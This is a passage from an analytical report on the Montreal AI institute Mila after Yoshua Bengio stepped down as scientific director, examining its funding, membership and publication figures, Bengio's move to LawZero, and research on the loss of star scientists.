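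The federal government has also given Mila work that does not depend on Bengio. Nichols reported that when Ottawa put the institute in charge of open-source AI in September 2026, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the funding under negotiation was "in the tens of millions" and added, "we're backing Mila". One day earlier, Canada and Germany had announced their support for LawZero.

The federal government thus appears to be dividing the work, with Mila responsible for openness and LawZero for building safe systems. This is good for Mila's budget and shows that ministers value the institute separately from its founder. It also makes ministers more likely to go to LawZero first for advice on catastrophic risks.

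### Bengio's advocacy and the titles he uses

Bengio cannot recommend policies in the two international reports he leads, so he makes recommendations elsewhere. In an interview with the news site Transformer before India's AI summit in February 2026, he spoke as a researcher rather than as the Safety Report's chair. He said that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, as they had with nuclear weapons, because each wanted the others to follow some rules. He did not expect the summit to produce treaties, but thought such meetings helped governments coordinate informally.

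He was more confrontational in his 2026 open letter, which urged researchers who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. Mila signed its partnership with one of those companies the same year.

The two positions are compatible, since a professor who tests Anthropic's models from outside does not work for Anthropic. But the letter would have been awkward for Mila if Bengio had still directed its research and helped to raise its funds. Now that he is only an advisor, he can criticise the companies more freely, and Mila can work with them without seeming to contradict its director.

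His listed affiliations do not show a steady move away from Mila. The Safety Report's February 2026 press release called him a professor at the Université de Montréal, scientific director of LawZero and scientific advisor of Mila. The UN's *Panel Members* lists his professorship first, then "Co-President of LawZero, and Founder of Mila". In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), listed him under Mila alone. Editors of his opinion articles and interviews might choose whichever title suited the subject, and on 4 December 2026 Scott used his LawZero titles.

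These differences probably reflect the habits of whoever drew up each list more than any decision by Bengio. Even so, LawZero mostly appears with Mila rather than in place of it. Mila also still presents him as one of its own at important moments. When the Quebec government announced new funding for the institute in February 2026, Mila (2026) named him as its founder and scientific advisor, alongside Pisano and Larochelle.

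The Singapore document is also a sign that Mila's standing in international safety research does not depend on Bengio alone. Two of the 14 members of its steering committee, Bengio and Tegan Maharaj, were affiliated with Mila. Only Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of California, Berkeley, had as many. The heads of several safety organisations would have been natural candidates for Maharaj's seat.

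### Larochelle's public role

Larochelle told Hemmadi that he plans to "go where I'm invited", which is modest for someone in his position. He seems to see public work mainly as a service that comes with the job, whereas Bengio looks for audiences because he has a warning to give.

He thinks Canada can lead in AI "in a different way" from Silicon Valley, by applying it to problems such as health and the environment and by adopting it responsibly. This message is closer to what the Canadian government wants to hear than Bengio's warnings are, and it suits Mila's search for industrial partners in Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

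Mila gives Larochelle a scientific role abroad. In its review of 2025, it described him as building international research collaborations and mentioned that he had just returned from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It presented Pisano as leading its diplomacy and credited Bengio with the Safety Report. The public duties Bengio had as director are therefore now split among several people, and he is still the one who warns about catastrophic risk.

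## Money, members and publications before and after

Mila did not visibly shrink in the months after Bengio stepped down. From autumn 2024 to autumn 2025, its faculty grew by 24% and its student numbers by 6%. Of its main annual figures, only the number of research projects clearly fell. In February 2026, the Quebec government granted it C$36 million.

These figures are a weak test of how much Mila needed Bengio. Most of them reflect choices that professors, students and governments made while he was still scientific director, and some of the largest sums Mila has announced since then are not part of its income.

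### Members and papers

Mila publishes its figures in an annual impact report. The last one Bengio co-signed as scientific director came out on 13 November 2024, according to Mila's *Rising to the occasion* (2024). The table compares the figures in that report with those Mila gave a year later, when Larochelle held the post.

| Measure | 2023–24 report | 2024–25 report | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
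| Faculty | 159 (37 new) | 197 (42 new) | Total at the time of each report |
| Student researchers | 1,154 | 1,222 | September 2024; October 2025 |
| Research projects | 734 | 657 | Projects involving Mila's faculty |
| Peer-reviewed articles | More than 700 | 725 | October to the following autumn |
| Papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML | More than 150 | More than 180 | NeurIPS 2023 to ICML 2024; NeurIPS 2024 to ICML 2025 |
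| Scholarships | 475 (C$8.56 million) | 474 (over C$9 million) | About a year each |
| Partner organisations | At least 127 | 176 | Total at the time of each report |
| Startups founded by Mila researchers | At least 41 | 53 | Total at the time of each report |

The earlier figures for partners and startups are the later totals minus that year's newcomers. They are minimums because some partners or startups may have left in between.

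Mila's faculty was already growing fast before the handover. Mila's *Impact Report 2021-22* counted 101 professors, and later reports imply about 122 the next year, an increase of roughly 21%. Growth was roughly 30% the year after that and 24% in the year of the handover, between the two earlier rates.

Mila added 42 professors but its total rose by only 38, so about four left. This is only weak evidence that few professors belonged to Mila mainly because Bengio led it. Professors hold their jobs elsewhere, so they would gain little by leaving, and one who had lost interest in Mila could easily stay on its list.

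For the same reason, a new member has not necessarily moved to Montreal. Mila can admit people who already work at a Quebec university, which raises its faculty count without adding research to the province. Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are a stricter measure because they come with federal money. In 2024–25, 14 Mila professors had their chairs renewed, compared with 13 the year before, and one received a new chair.

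The only warning sign is a drop of about 10% in the number of research projects, which had risen from 321 to 447, 599 and then 734. In its report, Mila does not comment on the drop and describes its professors as "highly engaged in research".

Bengio's move is unlikely to have caused the fall. The projects belong to individual professors, who had no reason to abandon 77 of them because someone else was chairing the Scientific Council. Several grants may have ended at about the same time, or Mila may have changed how it counts projects. The later report counts projects "currently underway", while the earlier one does not specify this. These explanations would be less plausible if the number fell again.

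Mila's published output was roughly steady. The earlier figure is given only as "more than 700" articles, so the later figure of 725 could be a small rise or a moderate fall. Output per professor fell from about 5.4 articles in 2021–22 (April to March) to at least 4.4 in 2023–24, then 3.7 in 2024–25. This decline began well before the handover. The most likely reason is that Mila added members faster than they could produce papers under its name.

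The number of conference papers rose by about a fifth, but the increase came too early to be a result of the change of director. The last of the three deadlines, for ICML 2025, was at the end of January 2025, so researchers had submitted all 180 or so papers before Bengio stepped down.

Mila reports more than 90 papers at the main conference of NeurIPS 2026. Researchers normally submit to NeurIPS in the spring, so much of this work probably dates from after the handover. The count shows that Mila's members still publish a lot at the field's top conferences. It cannot be fairly compared with the figure of 180, or with a third of it, because that figure covers three conferences of different sizes. A fair comparison would use Mila's count for an earlier NeurIPS, adjusted for the conference's growth.

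Partner organisations increased by up to 39%, and companies evidently did not leave in large numbers. In 2022–23 Mila reported a rise from 105 to 119 "industry partners", but this may be a narrower category than the 176 "partner organizations" of 2024–25, so the figures should not be treated as one series.

### Why a loss would appear late

Mila's deadline for supervision requests is about nine months before students start, so hardly any of the 1,222 students Mila counted in October 2025 applied knowing that Bengio would no longer be director.

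Even a sharp drop in applications would take years to show up in Mila's total number of students. If a quarter of the students were replaced each year, and the first group to apply after the handover were a fifth smaller than usual, the total would fall by only 5%. A few new professors could offset that by taking on more students.

Immigration rules could also have a larger effect than any change of director, because 66% of Mila's students come from outside Canada. The number and quality of applications would be a better early sign than enrolment, particularly if Mila counted applicants who wanted to work with Bengio separately.

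Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report* gives revenue of C$57.2 million. Mila's financial year seems to run from April to March. If so, it ended three days after Bengio stepped down, and the figure covers almost no time after his departure.

Federal funding takes even longer to reflect a change of director. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists a contribution for Mila's work with business, made under the national AI strategy, that began in 2021–22 and was due to end in 2025–26. An amendment extended it to 2026–27 on 14 March 2025, two weeks before the handover and before Bengio's move became public.

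A second Government of Canada record covers funding for Mila from 2025–26 to 2028–29 for a computing cluster for AI research. If a minister had lost confidence in Mila when Bengio stepped down, they would most likely have waited until the next renewal and offered less.

The table ends in October 2025, about seven months after the handover. Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* covers the following year and is a better place to look for an early effect on papers and partners. The full effect on doctoral students would not appear until about 2030, when most of those who joined under Bengio will have graduated.

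### New money since the handover

Mila has announced three sums since Bengio stepped down: C$250 million for a computing hub, US$100 million for a venture fund, and C$36 million from Quebec. Together they come to more than C$400 million, about seven times Mila's annual revenue. Only the Quebec money is clearly a grant to Mila.

#### The Quebec grant

The grant, which Mila announced on 27 February 2026, is meant to strengthen Mila's university research network and to train and attract talent. According to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*, the money comes from the province's five-year innovation strategy. Neither Mila nor BetaKit says how many years the grant covers.

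This grant offers the closest to a proper before-and-after comparison, because Quebec made a very similar one while Bengio was director. According to Gouvernement du Québec's *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), the earlier grant was worth C$21 million over three years, or C$7 million a year. It came from the same strategy and had nearly the same purposes. The province announced it in April 2023, so the new grant arrived just as the old one was due to run out.

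Quebec has probably increased its yearly support for Mila since the handover. The new grant would average less than C$7 million a year only if it lasted more than five years, which seems unlikely because the innovation strategy it comes from ends in 2027.

Quebec's earlier pledge was larger. BetaKit reports that in 2018 the province pledged up to C$80 million over five years, or up to C$16 million a year. Unless Mila received other provincial money after 2023, its funding from Quebec fell by more than half while Bengio, its founder, was scientific director. The province's budget and plans for AI evidently mattered more than who held the post.

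Bengio attended the 2026 announcement and may still have helped with the grant. But the ministers' published reasons were about skilled workers, productivity and business, which are closer to Larochelle's interests than to Bengio's.

#### The computing hub and the venture fund

At the ALL IN conference in September 2025, Mila announced the Sovereign AI Research Hub with the data-centre companies 5C and Hypertec, along with a new campus in LaSalle, a borough of Montreal. Mila is to contribute its expertise and help researchers and startups get secure access to powerful computers. The whole project is valued at C$250 million, but Mila does not say how much each partner will pay, so the figure can't be counted as a gain in Mila's budget. Mila's researchers could still benefit a good deal from the computers.

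Larochelle had been scientific director for about three weeks at that point. A deal of this size takes months to negotiate, so Mila's executives must have negotiated most of it before he arrived. The deal is evidence that companies would still make large commitments alongside Mila when it had only an interim scientific director.

The Venture Scientist Fund, which Mila (2026) announced with the investment firm Inovia Capital on 21 January, is less directly Mila's money. Its US$100 million is a fundraising target, which the partners were still aiming for in June, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The fund is to invest in at least 55 startups from any of Canada's three national AI institutes, so companies in Toronto and Edmonton will also compete for it.

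BetaKit links Mila's renewed focus on commercialising research to Larochelle's appointment. He has encouraged it, but the idea of a fund for "scientist-led" companies is older. In July 2025, while Charlin was still interim director, the institutes asked Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, to help set up a C$75 million fund of this kind, according to a letter obtained by The Logic.

#### Federal promises

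The national AI strategy of June 2026 promised more than C$200 million to Mila, Amii, the Vector Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to McLauchlan, this included C$130 million for turning research into businesses and C$50 million for the Safety Institute. It also included about 70 more appointments through the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme. Mila will get only a share of this. The chairs could matter most for Mila's research, because they would help it recruit or keep professors.

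Mila was also negotiating separate federal money for open-source AI in September 2026. BetaKit reported that Amii had received its own national task, a C$13 million programme to teach Canadians about AI. Ottawa seems to be giving each institute a job that suits it, which makes Mila's funding depend more on how well it does that job than on its founder's reputation.

Mila's access to computing also grew. With Université Laval and the computing organisation Calcul Québec, it launched a cluster named TamIA in April 2025, which was to have 75 servers when complete. In September 2026 Université Laval (2026) announced another cluster on its campus, in partnership with Mila and the Vector Institute, and expected it to be fully running that autumn. Professors need these clusters to train models, so better access should help Mila recruit professors regardless of who its director is.

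### Gifts for Bengio's work

Donors gave Mila nearly C$2 million in 2024–25 to support Bengio's "global leadership in AI safety, public policy, and risk mitigation". This money depended on him more directly than any other income Mila has disclosed. It made up only about 3.5% of Mila's revenue that year, so Mila could lose all of it without much harm to its other work. The loss would mainly affect the staff who help Bengio with international policy.

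Donors who want to support Bengio can now give to LawZero. It raised about US$5 million more in the first three months after its launch, Hemmadi reported. That is over three times what Mila raised for Bengio's work in a year.

LawZero did not necessarily take the money from Mila. The Gates Foundation's grant and the computing resources NVIDIA donated to LawZero both support technical research, while Mila's donors were paying for something different, such as Bengio's advice to governments. Several Mila employees still worked on the International AI Safety Report in 2026, so a donor who cares mostly about policy would have a reason to give to Mila.

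New money for Bengio's technical research will most likely go mainly to LawZero, while Mila keeps some gifts for his policy work. Some donors may well have moved from Mila to LawZero, but only a list of who gave to each organisation before and after June 2025 would show this. A fall in Mila's total donations would not prove it, because a donor might have finished paying a grant.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

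In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang measured how much other researchers lose when a leading scientist dies. They studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, following their co-authors and comparing them with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. Sudden deaths are useful for this research because, unlike resignations, they rarely happen in response to how well a laboratory is doing.

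The co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss was greatest for people who worked on ideas close to the star's. Working at the same university made much less difference. This suggests that the co-authors missed the star's ideas more than the help of an influential colleague nearby.

A loss of that size would be very hard to see in Mila's figures. If Bengio's regular collaborators wrote a quarter of Mila's 725 articles, a fall of 5% to 8% in their output would mean 9 to 15 fewer articles a year. Their real share might be higher or lower, but ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide a drop like this.

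Azoulay and his colleagues also had a comparison group, which the table lacks. AI research was growing almost everywhere in 2025, so Mila might have grown even faster if Bengio had stayed as director. The Vector Institute and Amii are the natural comparison because they share Mila's federal programme and recruit from the same pool of researchers. If Mila's applications and papers fell behind theirs from 2026, that would be much better evidence of a loss than any change in Mila's own totals.

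Bengio's departure should also be less disruptive than a death. He planned it, kept his students, and went on writing papers with Mila's researchers. His papers still count towards Mila's total. He gave up mostly administrative work, and the study's results suggest that collaborators miss a star's ideas most.

Some of Bengio's collaborators may have lost part of his attention in 2023, when he turned to catastrophic risks, rather than at the handover. Colleagues who shared his older interests probably saw less of him from then on, whatever his title at Mila. A study of his influence on Mila's research should therefore start in 2023 and track his former co-authors by subject.
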